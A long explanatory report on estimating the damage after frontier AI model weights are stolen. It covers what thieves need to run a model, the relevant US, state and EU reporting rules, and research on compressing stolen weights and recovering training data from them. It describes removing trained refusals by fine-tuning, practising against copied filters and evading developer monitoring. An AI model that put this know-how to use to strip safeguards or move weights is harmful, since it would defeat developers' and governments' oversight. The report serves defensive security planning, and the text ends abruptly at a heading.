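# Damage assessment after the theft of frontier AI model weights

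## What does a damage assessment of stolen weights have to estimate?

A damage assessment is a formal estimate of the actual and potential harm from a loss of secrets or technology. An AI company might need one if someone copies the weights of its frontier models, which are the files of numbers that make the most capable current AI systems work. The developer and its government will both want to know what the thief can do with them. How to respond and who did it are separate questions, although the thief's identity affects the estimate because losing a copy to a small gang is very different from losing one to a large state.

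### Weights, and what it takes to run them

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. In training, a developer feeds the network an enormous number of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the connections slightly whenever the output is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the main stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The weights are the strengths of the connections when training ends. They contain what the model has learned and, with the right software, are enough to run it.

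Inference means running a trained model to produce output. The model reads and writes in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. Inference costs much less than training, which is why people worry about weights in particular. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was already writing about protecting its unreleased weights in October 2023, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. A few months later, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the American research organisation RAND, gave the argument its standard form. It drew on interviews with 32 experts, including people from AI companies, the security industry and government.

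RAND reasons that weights condense everything expensive about a model (the computing, the training data and the improvements in method) into one file. Training cost a reported $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those expenses and, according to RAND, needs only two other things, one of which is computing power for inference. RAND put the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, $78 million buys more than 15 trillion tokens of output, or nearly 12 trillion words.

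The calculation uses a 2024 price and assumes, generously, that the thief can run the model as cheaply as a large company does. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A good answer to a hard question therefore uses far more tokens than it once did, so a thief's supply of chips matters more than RAND's figure suggests.

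The thief also needs the architecture, the structure that the developer fixed before training and that determines how the weights fit together. RAND thought a thief might infer it from the weights themselves. But Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND report, said in an interview that this is not always fully possible, and that the thief would also need some skill in machine learning (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). Nevo still called these "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights.

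Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Safeguards against misuse can be part of the model or of the system around it. Developers train some into the weights, so that the model refuses certain requests. They run others on their own machines, such as filters on inputs and outputs, and monitoring of what customers do. A thief who runs the weights independently immediately escapes the filters and the monitoring.

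A stolen model keeps its trained refusals, but the thief can try to remove them by fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small amount of data to change its behaviour or skills. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples. Nevo treated it as established that a thief could remove trained refusals by fine-tuning.

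### Why a stolen model is unlike a stolen document

A damage assessment that considers only what the thief has learned from stolen weights will miss most of the harm, because the thief can also use the model. Anyone with the weights, chips and software can have it write computer code, answer chemistry questions or translate intercepted messages, without knowing how the developer made it. By contrast, a rival who copies the drawings of a jet engine learns how the engine goes together but still needs metallurgists, machine tools and years of practice to build one that flies.

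The developer also cannot take the weights back, even in the first hour after the theft. The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, though more people have copies of those. Bengio and colleagues point out that websites can delete their copies of an open-weight model, but a motivated person can still find one that somebody stored or posted elsewhere.

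In "LLMjacking", a crime that has become common in 2026, criminals hijack a company's paid access to AI models and resell it. Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and of as much as $1 million in total at some victims, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). Those losses stop when the victim revokes the stolen credentials, but no one can revoke a file of weights on somebody else's server.

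### The chain of questions

*Certified Safe* (2024), a paper in favour of government approval for frontier AI projects, makes the most sweeping claim about what a thief gains: having a model's weights is "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) is nearly as strong, warning that a theft could wipe out potentially years of technological advantage. These claims may be right about some thieves but can't be right about all of them, because a company that trained a model also has the chips to serve it, the engineers who know its quirks, and the data and methods to build the next one, which a thief may lack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes a more careful statement from Nevo and colleagues, that weights let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost "in some (though not all) cases".

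A damage assessment has to find out which case this is. The estimate breaks down into six questions, and each takes for granted a usable answer to the ones above it:

1. What did the thief take? It could be the complete final weights, a part of them, an unfinished version, or the weights together with the software and notes that make them easier to use.
2. Can the thief run the model at all, given its chips, software and people?
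3. At what scale? One slow copy that serves a handful of users is a different asset from thousands of copies at work day and night.
4. Which safeguards still hold once the model is on the thief's machines?
5. How soon can the thief rely on the model for its purpose? This is the time to use, counted from the theft.
6. What is the marginal gain, meaning what can the thief do with the stolen model that it could not do with the best alternative open to it?

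People tend to skip the last question. Bengio and colleagues call the same idea marginal risk when discussing whether to publish a model's weights. The relevant risk is the one a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A thief's alternatives include any model it has built itself, any open-weight model it can download, and access to the same model through a paid or hijacked account. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent tests.

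The six questions form a chain, so serious damage is unlikely if any one "yes" is unlikely. Suppose an assessor turns each into a yes-or-no question (does the thief have a complete copy, can it run it) and gives every "yes" a probability of 90 per cent, assuming a "yes" to all the questions before. The chance that the theft does serious damage is then 0.9 to the sixth power, or about 53 per cent. If one of the six probabilities falls to 10 per cent, say because the thief has hardly any chips, the chance of serious damage drops to about 6 per cent. Even if further work makes the assessor certain that the other five answers are "yes", the chance rises only to 10 per cent, because it can't exceed the lowest of the six probabilities.

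The first days of an investigation are best spent on whichever answer looks both low and uncertain. But a low answer may not stay low, because the thief can rent chips, hire engineers or wait. The thief can also sell the weights, and then the same questions have to be answered for the buyer. Finding that the thief cannot run the model is therefore only limited evidence about the eventual damage.

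### One model and three thieves

Developers keep the details of their models secret, so the calculations here use an invented one. It has 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. Like many large models, it uses only a small share of them, here 100 billion, to process each token. The total number of parameters determines how much memory the thief's machines need, and the number active determines how much computation each token takes. At one or two bytes per parameter, the file takes up 2 to 4 terabytes, which fits RAND's description of frontier models as terabytes in size.

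The thieves are invented too: a criminal group with a few servers, a middle-sized state with a few thousand AI chips, and a leading AI state with hundreds of thousands of chips.

A criminal group, a leading AI state and a middle-sized state would face different limits on what they could gain from the same stolen weights. The criminal group would have trouble running the model at all, and certainly running it at scale. It also has decent alternatives, since it can download an open-weight model for free or hijack somebody's account. The leading AI state has the chips and engineers it needs, but the stolen model may add little if its own models are nearly as good. The middle-sized state could plausibly gain the most relative to where it started, because it has enough chips to make real use of the model and nothing comparable of its own.

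The damage from a theft depends on the thief's purpose as much as its means. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, points out that a state such as Russia, short of chips and economies of scale, could not sell access to a stolen model at a price that competes with OpenAI's. The commercial loss from that theft would be minor. But the same state might still use the model for espionage or cyberattacks, which don't require it to compete on price.

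How quickly the damage fades also depends on the attacker's purpose. Nevo made this point when Rodriguez asked whether a stolen model loses its value once the next generation appears. If countries are competing to have the best models, newer ones do reduce the advantage, though the country behind the theft might still gain years. If the fear is that someone will use the stolen model to do "something terrible", the arrival of a better model a few months later doesn't reduce that danger.

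A single estimate for an average thief can understate the danger, because a thief that is strong on one link in the chain is usually strong on others. A state with plenty of chips, for example, usually has the engineers as well. Suppose there are just two links, and the developer thinks the thief is equally likely to be strong, with a 90 per cent chance of success on each link, or weak, with a 10 per cent chance on each. The strong thief has an 81 per cent chance of succeeding on both links and the weak thief has a 1 per cent chance, which average to 41 per cent. Averaging the links first gives 50 per cent on each, and multiplying those gives only 25 per cent. A developer that does not know who stole its weights should therefore estimate the whole chain for each suspect, then average the results according to how likely each suspect is.

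### Has anyone stolen a frontier model's weights?

Apparently not, or at least not in any case that has become public. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights seems to have come to light in the year since. (RAND's remark that one leading model, and arguably two, had already leaked refers to earlier and smaller models from Meta and Mistral.)

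Several events in 2026 could be mistaken for weight theft. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, covers two of them. In one, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, accused Chinese firms of using large networks of accounts to extract Claude's capabilities. This is distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, which doesn't require access to the weights. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much such a campaign adds to the copier's model. In the other, Anthropic published 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, through a packaging error. This exposed software that runs around the model, but not the weights.

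In another case, outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected companies, partly by guessing its online address. Techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), which repeats a Bloomberg report, contrasts this with wholesale theft. The intruders could use the model, presumably for as long as Anthropic did not block them.

The closest thing to a real case happened in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, a company that hosts and adapts models for other businesses. Criminals broke into a cloud provider that Fireworks used, and from there reached Fireworks's development machines. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) reports that the data they accessed included unfinished model weights belonging to a few customers. *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (Seyfferth, 2026) also lists model weights among the affected data, while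 Greig mentions only datasets and "other AI-related data". Neither 杨 nor Greig names a frontier developer among the victims. According to 杨, the group wanted access tokens to resell, so the weights may have been incidental. This theft scores low on the first question in the chain.

The public record could be incomplete because victims may not know about a theft, and companies that do find out often play it down. In the SolarWinds intrusion, which began in 2019 and which investigators attribute to Russian intelligence, the attackers spent about 14 months inside government and company networks before anyone caught them. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that outsiders still do not fully know what the attackers copied.

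RAND's report deliberately leaves out planning for harm after a theft, which RAND considered important but thought others should do. The report covers how attackers might reach the weights and five levels of protection against them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, puts the number of distinct attack routes at 38.

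## Who would assess the damage, and under what rules?

In the United States, nobody clearly has the job of assessing the damage after a theft of weights. The government has a detailed procedure for losses of classified intelligence and a less detailed one for break-ins at defence contractors. Neither fits a private company that loses the weights of a commercial model. Two states have passed reporting laws for AI developers, but both require developers to report a theft only if it injures someone.

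### The procedure for classified intelligence

The closest thing to a standard is Intelligence Community Directive 732, which binds the American intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees them, issued it on June 27, 2014, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *DNI Issues New Policy on Leak Damage Assessments*. The directive, published as the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Damage Assessments*, requires the agencies to assess the damage after any actual or suspected compromise of classified intelligence that may harm national security, even without proof that anyone has used the material.

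If the intelligence came from a single agency and affects no other, the head of that agency runs the assessment. Otherwise the agencies run it jointly, and the National Counterintelligence Executive, who coordinates defence against foreign spies, either leads the team or supports it. Everyone affected checks the draft for factual errors. The work must not unduly interfere with a criminal investigation.

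The directive distinguishes a damage assessment from an "equity review", which is closer to an inventory. The review identifies what may be missing, who produced it, which agencies have a stake in it (their "equity") and which operations the loss could affect, without analysis or recommendations. After a theft of weights, the equivalent would be a list of the copied files and of the customers and government offices that depend on the model. A developer could probably draw that up quickly, but it would be enough to answer only the first of the six questions in the chain.

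It is unclear whether the 2014 directive is still in force as written. *Damage Assessments*, a web page from the coordinating office, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, still described the same duties in 2020. Anyone relying on the directive today should first confirm that nothing has replaced it.

A full assessment must contain ten elements, and most of them make sense for weights.

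| Required element | Applied to stolen weights | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| The compromised intelligence, including sources, methods and technologies | Which model and version, and any software or notes that went with it | Carries over |
| The circumstances of the loss | How the thief reached and copied the files | Carries over |
| The impact, judged by classification level, amount, duration, agencies affected and life cycle of the systems involved | Results of dangerous-capability tests in place of a classification level; time until rivals catch up in place of a life cycle | Needs rewording |
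| Actual or potential damage to national security | What the thief can newly do, and to whom | Needs rewording |
| Foreign involvement, methods and targeting | The same | Carries over |
| Systemic weaknesses that helped the thief | Security at the developer and at its cloud providers | Carries over |
| Likelihood and consequences of further disclosure | Resale, leaks or publication of the weights | Carries over |
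| Areas where more damage may occur without corrective action | Attacks that the thief works out on its own copy, then tries on the developer's live service | Needs rewording |
| Recommendations to prevent a repeat | The same | Carries over |
| A summary of findings, to limit damage from future losses | A version that other developers can read | Carries over, if the company agrees to share it |

Seven of the ten carry over to the theft of model weights with little change, but five of those seven concern how the loss happened or how to prevent another. Those five would help the developer repair its security, but not assess how dangerous the stolen copy is.

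The measures of impact need the most work. The amount stolen is a poor guide to the damage, because half of a weights file could be worthless, whereas half of a stack of secret cables may be worth about half as much to a spy as the whole stack. The duration of the compromise matters a great deal when a spy photographs documents for ten years, but it is also a poor guide here because a thief needs to copy the weights only once.

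The directive has no separate element for the thief's computing power, its skills, the surviving safeguards, the time it would need to put the model to use, or its marginal gain. An assessor would have to fit all of these under "actual or potential damage", which the directive gives no method for assessing. The drafters presumably saw no need for one, because a foreign service that obtains a secret report can usually read it the same day. Someone adapting the directive to weights should add at least two elements, one for the computing power the thief can obtain and one for the date by which it could rely on the model.

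### Why the directive would rarely apply

The directive covers classified national intelligence, but a frontier model is normally the private property of the company that trained it. Government departments follow their own policies for other kinds of loss.

A possible exception is a model that an agency has fine-tuned on classified reports. Its weights may contain some of what was in those reports, so their theft could well trigger a formal assessment. Even then, the directive would require the agencies to assess only the loss of the intelligence, not what the thief could do with the model.

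Intelligence agencies could study a theft on their own initiative, but the directive gives them no right to a private company's logs or test results. It also doesn't require them to share their conclusions with the company.

### The rule for defence contractors

The Defense Department has long had a similar problem with its suppliers, which keep sensitive but unclassified designs on their own networks. It handles the problem by contract. A standard clause in its purchasing rules, DFARS 252.204-7012, sets out what a supplier must do after a break-in. The version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) works as follows:

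1. The contractor looks for evidence of compromise, down to the particular servers, data and user accounts.
2. It reports the incident to the department within 72 hours of discovering it.
3. It sends any malicious software that it has isolated to the department's Cyber Crime Center.
4. It keeps images of the affected systems, and the relevant network monitoring data, for at least 90 days after the report.
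5. On request, it gives the department access to whatever else a forensic analysis requires.
6. If the department decides to assess the damage, the contractor hands over the evidence it has kept.

A "compromise" under the clause includes a case in which someone may have copied information to unauthorised media, whether or not anyone was harmed. Weight theft reasonably fits that description.

According to the Department of Defense's *DoD damage assessment activities*, the office that needed the contractor's work decides whether it wants the evidence and later declares the assessment complete. An older Department of Defense guide also gives a role to damage assessment offices in the military services, so the government has people whose job is to assess damage.

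In return, the government must protect the contractor's trade secrets from unauthorised release. The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* also bars officials from treating a reported incident, by itself, as evidence that the contractor's security was inadequate. Without that rule, a company might keep quiet for fear of being penalised. The clause is still in use. A July memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, refers to it as the basis for contractors' minimum security requirements.

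Most frontier models would still fall outside the clause. It protects information that a company holds in support of a military contract, and contracts solely for off-the-shelf products don't include it. A model trained for the general public is unlikely to qualify even if the military buys access, though a version adapted for a particular military contract is more likely to be covered. If the contract lacks the clause, the contracting officer has to warn colleagues that a damage assessment may count as a change to the contract. The military and the company might then have to negotiate terms while the evidence is freshest.

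The clause is still the best template available, and the government could name model weights in its contracts with AI developers. The 90-day period would probably have to be longer. If the first sign that someone is using the stolen model appears after four months, the developer may already have deleted the system images that would show what the thief copied.

### What a developer must report

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), already in force, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery. Exfiltration of weights, meaning their unauthorised removal, counts as such an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A 24-hour deadline applies to critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, so it doesn't cover a theft that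 hasn't already caused death or injury. A developer whose weights are stolen could still report the theft voluntarily through the secure portal on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page.

New York's RAISE Act requires faster reporting than California's law but doesn't cover more incidents. A developer will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred. Reports will go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident, including the condition about death or bodily injury. The bill became law on March 27, according to LegiPlex's *New York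 Senate Bill S08828* (2026), and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

An earlier bill from the New York State Senate was broader, making theft of weights reportable if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", even without injury. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, those reports would have gone to the state's attorney general and its homeland security division, also within 72 hours. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which followed in the new year.

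One argument for the narrower wording is that the definition also covers mere unauthorised access to weights, so without the injury condition a developer might have to report every employee who opened a folder of weights without permission. But legislators could have dropped the condition for exfiltration alone. If a thief copied the entire example model, neither state's law would require a report unless someone was hurt. If someone was hurt a year later, the developer would have to report it only after connecting the injury to the stolen copy, and the records that would prove the connection are on the thief's machines.

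Both laws also define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, so they don't cover capable models trained with less. Both require the largest developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights, but the public may never learn if those protections fail.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must first report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving it, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The Code lists exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, for which the first report is due within five days. Its glossary, in the EU Artificial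 Intelligence Act's *AI Act Documents*, defines exfiltration as access to or transfer of weights by the model itself or an "unauthorised actor", whether or not any harm follows.

Theft alone probably counts as a serious incident, since the Code would otherwise have little reason to mention it. But a reluctant developer could argue that a theft nobody has yet exploited is only a "near miss", the Code's term for a serious incident that could have happened but didn't. The Code's glossary gives priority to the definitions in the AI Act, and the Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death, the disruption of critical infrastructure or serious harm to property. If theft alone is enough, EU officials could learn of a theft from an American developer before US officials do.

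Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes a different trigger for American law. Before releasing a frontier system, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the system poses no unacceptable threat. Any event that weakened a claim in the argument would be an incident, and the developer would have to report it to a government agency within 24 hours. A theft would often qualify, for instance when the argument relies on the developer's filters and monitoring, because a stolen copy can run without them. The agency could then demand documents and access to the model, which is much of what a damage assessor would need.

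Ortega takes the idea from other dangerous industries, which report failures before anyone is hurt. In 2024 an American nuclear operator notified its regulator that a plant's secondary containment had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested a meltdown was imminent. The proposal is less useful for assessing theft because it covers only systems already released to the public, and the most damaging theft might well be of a model that the developer has held back. Ortega also concedes that developers would have an incentive to claim as little as possible in their national security cases, and suggests that a government body review them before release.

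### How ready is the US government?

*AI Emergency Preparedness* examines a scenario in which a foreign state, probably with an insider's help, steals a model that an American developer has paused because its safeguards aren't ready. The state then uses the model to build more powerful ones. The paper finds that officials may hear of the danger late or not at all, that a junior official who does hear may not know whom to tell, and that a senior one may not understand why it matters. It concentrates on prevention because the government can do little once the weights are stolen.

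These findings come from an imagined case rather than a drill, so they show where the system could break down but not how likely that is. The paper recommends a hotline with trained staff, auditors inside AI companies, a dedicated emergency office and regular exercises. These would all help an assessor start sooner, but none is specifically about estimating what a thief can do with what it stole.

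Some of the rules have changed since 2024. The paper relied on President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to tell the federal government who possessed the weights and how they were protected. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Researchers have meanwhile published a good deal on AI emergencies, but mostly on loss of control rather than theft. The response frameworks listed in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026), including work from RAND and Apollo Research, focus mainly on containing AI systems that escape human control, whereas after a theft a human organisation controls the model and intends to keep it running.

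### Who knows what

Even with prompt reporting, neither the developer nor the government could complete the estimate alone.

The developer knows how much memory the model needs, what software it runs on, and how it performed on tests of dangerous skills, with and without safeguards. It can fine-tune its own copy of the weights to see how easily the refusals disappear. It also holds most of the logs that might show what left its network.

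The government probably knows more about the thief than the company does. Its intelligence agencies may know how many chips the suspect has, who its engineers are and roughly what it wants the model for. A company can guess at these things from export records and job advertisements, but it can't lawfully intercept messages.

The developer can therefore largely settle two of the six questions alone, what the thief took and which safeguards survive. The other four need facts from both the developer and the government. Judging how widely the middle-sized state could use the example model requires comparing the developer's figure for the chips each copy needs with the government's count of the chips that state owns. Judging marginal gain also requires both, because the developer knows how good the stolen model is, but only an intelligence agency is likely to know how good the thief's best secret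 model is.

The two halves are hard to combine. An agency can't readily show its chip count to an engineer without a security clearance, since the number may reveal how the agency got it. The company won't want details of its architecture to circulate among officials and their consultants. Under the contractor clause, evidence goes from the company to the department, but the clause doesn't oblige the department to tell the company what it found.

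Each side also has reasons to distort the estimate. A developer that plays down the damage protects its sales and its position in any lawsuit, and it may avoid demands for government control of its work. California and New York both forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but they exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. In the first week of an investigation, many optimistic guesses would pass that test. A developer might instead exaggerate, because an alarming account of what the thief now has advertises the model and helps a company that wants the government to cut off a rival's supply of chips.

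An intelligence agency may understate the damage because it missed the warning signs, or because a frank account would expose its sources. It may overstate the damage if it is seeking money or new powers. Critics said the 1999 inquiry into Chinese nuclear espionage and the official accounts of Edward Snowden's leaks exaggerated the damage.

Small distortions can have a large effect because the six probabilities are multiplied together. If whoever supplies the figures lowers each one from an honest 90 per cent to 80 per cent, the estimated chance of serious damage falls from about 53 per cent to 26 per cent, and the dishonesty would be hard to prove. An assessment should therefore record who supplied each figure and on what evidence, so that a reader who distrusts one side can recalculate the result.

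## What exactly did the thief get?

A developer keeps many versions of each model, and some are more dangerous than others. A thief inside its network may also have copied software, data or documents that make the weights more useful. The assessor therefore needs an inventory of what was stolen. The assessor may not know for weeks whether the thief took a particular item. Until then, it is safer to estimate the damage both with and without the item than to assume that the thief missed it.

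| Item | What to find out | Why it changes the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Is it the finished model, or a snapshot from earlier in training? | An unfinished model may be weaker, or need more training |
| Completeness | Does the thief have every part, all from the same version? | Part of a model may not run |
| Encryption | Could the thief read the files, or get the keys? | Encrypted weights are useless without the keys |
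| Precision | How many bits does the copy use for each parameter? | Heavy compression damages the model |
| Version without safety training | Did the thief reach one? | There are few or no refusals to remove |
| Serving software and tokenizer | Did they go too, or are they already public? | They save the thief engineering work |
| Agent software | Did the thief get the tools and instructions for long tasks? | The model may achieve much more with them |
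| Filters | Did the thief copy the systems that screen requests? | It can practise getting past them |
| Training code and data | How much, and for which stage of training? | They could help the thief build its next model |
| Staff know-how | Which documents, messages and people could the thief reach? | The same, and it may outlast the stolen model |

### Which version, and is it complete?

Product names don't reliably identify which weights were stolen. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to the public and Claude Mythos 5.1 only to vetted users, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations of one model, with identical weights. They differ in the safeguards Anthropic applies in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anyone who stole the weights of one would also have the weights of the other.

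Anthropic also saves snapshots during training and keeps a "helpful-only" version without safeguards for safety testing, because testers can't measure a model's dangerous knowledge if it refuses to answer their questions. The outside experts who tested whether Mythos 5.1 could help with biological and chemical weapons generally used a helpful-only snapshot. A thief who wanted that kind of help could find the snapshot more valuable than the finished product.

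A helpful-only version has some weaknesses. The one in these tests came from earlier in training, and it still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic also suspects it was more prone than the finished model to make overconfident plans and guess figures. Investigators should still check the servers used for safety testing as carefully as those that serve customers.

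Half of a weights file could be worthless because each token has to pass through all the layers in order. But the thief may already have copied the other half earlier. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) tested a defence in which the developer keeps rearranging the weights, without changing what the model does, so that pieces copied at different times no longer fit together. It found that an attacker could easily undo this for one layer of a small model, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

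Encryption helps only if the weights were encrypted where the thief got in. A developer normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a thief who broke into a machine serving customers may have found them readable.

### The software around the model

A model reads and writes numbers, and the tokenizer determines which piece of text each number stands for. With the wrong tokenizer, even a perfect copy of the weights produces gibberish. The thief may not have to steal the tokenizer, however. OpenAI published the tokenizer for its open-weight gpt-oss models, and that tokenizer extends the one that GPT-4o and o4-mini use.

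Serving software, which runs the model for many users at once, also has free substitutes, but the developer's own version may be faster. One common way to speed up a large model is to have a small "draft" model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them. If the thief copied the draft model too, the stolen model could answer faster on the same chips.

Agent software gives a model tools, a place to keep notes and instructions for working through long tasks. A thief without the developer's agent software might lose a lot on some tasks and almost nothing on others. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that letting the model keep notes in files improved its play at Slay the Spire, a card game, three times more than it improved an older model's. But Fable 5 finished the video game Pokémon FireRed with a minimal set-up that showed it only the screen, while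 earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with elaborate helper software.

### Why the volume of data is a poor guide

Investigators may learn how much data left the network before they learn what it was. The example model's 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes at 16 bits each. If the logs show that 290 gigabytes left, the thief could have a rough, compressed copy of the whole model, even though 290 gigabytes is only 7 per cent of its full size.

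A model can still work when each weight is stored less precisely. Developers routinely shrink their own models to a half or a quarter of the original size to serve them more cheaply. OpenAI released its larger gpt-oss model with most of its 117 billion parameters stored at a little over 4 bits each. At 4 bits, the example model takes up 1 terabyte. A thief who took 1 terabyte might therefore have a complete working copy, or only a quarter of a 16-bit copy, which wouldn't run.

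Brown and colleagues tested how much further a thief could compress a model than its developer would. A developer needs a compressed model that works well immediately, whereas a thief can accept a damaged one and repair it later with more training. Most of their evidence comes from Qwen2-1.5B, a small open-weight model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compressed it to three sizes, then retrained each copy on 1 billion tokens, about 0.01 per cent of the amount used in its original training.

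A model compressed to 1.15 bits per parameter and then retrained scored 54.9 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects, down only slightly from 56.5 per cent before compression. A model that started from random weights and got the same retraining scored 25.6 per cent, about what guessing achieves. The retraining had not taught the model its subjects again, so most of that knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

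| Bits per parameter | Size of the example model | Model tested | MMLU score, original and repaired copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.01 | 750 GB | Qwen2-7B | 70.5 → 65.5 |
| 2.26 | 565 GB | Qwen2-7B | 70.5 → 61.2 |
| 2.03 | 510 GB | Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 → 55.5 |
| 1.5 | 375 GB | Qwen2-7B | 70.5 → 48.5 |
| 1.15 | 290 GB | Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 → 54.9 |
| 0.58 | 145 GB | Qwen2-1.5B | 56.5 → 48.4 |

The results for the 7-billion-parameter model were much weaker. At 1.5 bits it lost 22 points and scored below the uncompressed 1.5-billion-parameter model, so a thief would have been better off with the smaller one. This is probably because Brown and colleagues retrained the larger model on only 50 million tokens, a twentieth as many. Longer retraining might have closed much of the gap, but some thieves would not have enough computing power to do it.

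Even the best result is less impressive when measured by how well the model predicts ordinary web text. The small model's loss, which is higher when predictions are worse, rose from 3.28 to 3.69 at 1.15 bits. On average, the original's uncertainty about the next token was equivalent to a choice among 27 equally likely options, and the repaired copy's to a choice among 40. A multiple-choice exam may also miss damage that matters in long programming or hacking tasks, where small errors accumulate.

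Brown and colleagues suggest that larger models are easier to compress, perhaps by as much as 160 times. This estimate rests on Llama-3-70B, which has 70 billion parameters. They lacked the computing resources to fully test the compressed model, so they only compared the numbers in the original and compressed files. That comparison could make large models seem easier to compress than they are, because their individual weights tend to be smaller, which makes the errors look smaller too. Llama-3-70B is also the largest model they examined, and the example model has nearly 30 times as many parameters.

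The assessor should therefore treat 290 gigabytes as a possible copy of the whole model, but not assume that the copy works well. The developer still has the original, so it can compress a copy to the size that left the network, retrain it with the computing power each suspect probably has, and test what the model can still do. If the result is worse than the best open-weight model, the thief has gained little. The developer can also look for unexplained computing work on the machines that held the weights, since compression on this scale takes a lot of computation.

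A large outflow of data might not include the weights, because it could consist of customer records or old datasets. Network logs may show no sign of the theft if an insider carried the weights out on a drive.

### What the weights reveal about how the developer made them

A thief who wants to build its own models will study the stolen weights for clues. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), discusses the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. It sorts these "algorithmic insights" into three kinds, according to whether they improve the main training run, later refinement of the model, or the running of the finished model.

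Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the innovations behind them, but don't list which. The most visible is probably the architecture, since the sizes of the blocks of numbers show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. The weights contain no direct record of the order of the training data, the training settings or the experiments that failed. Knowing which experiments failed is valuable to a rival because it shows what not to spend money on.

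Researchers have had some success working backwards from weights to training data, though mostly with small models and only for fine-tuning. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, start with a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. The difference gives the direction in which the unknown data moved the weights. They then search a large collection of public text for documents that would move the weights in the same direction, and train a fresh model on those.

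Morris and colleagues recovered a useful substitute for the training data, not the data itself. In one test, the original model had learned to sort news stories into four categories. A model trained on the documents they selected got 80 per cent right, compared with 65 per cent for randomly chosen documents and 88 per cent for the real data. That was the best result among three classification tasks. On another, with 14 categories, the selected documents raised accuracy from 40 to 60 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for the real data.

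*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the share of the fine-tuning data that came from each kind of source. Its average error was as low as 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, small models from 2018 and 2019. This method also needs the weights from before and after fine-tuning, so a thief who took an early snapshot along with the final model can learn more than one who took only the final model.

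Training data sometimes can't be recovered exactly from a model's weights, even in principle. *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models* (2025) illustrates this with a straight line fitted to two points. The points (0,0) and (1,1) give the same line as (1,1) and (2,2), so nobody can tell from the line which pair produced it. But a language model has far more parameters and can memorise some of its training text word for word, so the developer can't rule out that the thief will extract some of its private data.

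Stealing the training data directly would avoid this guesswork. But RAND pointed out in 2024 that developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so a well-funded rival may already have something similar. Losing the code that cleans and selects the data, or material the developer created itself, would be more serious.

### When know-how is worth more than the weights

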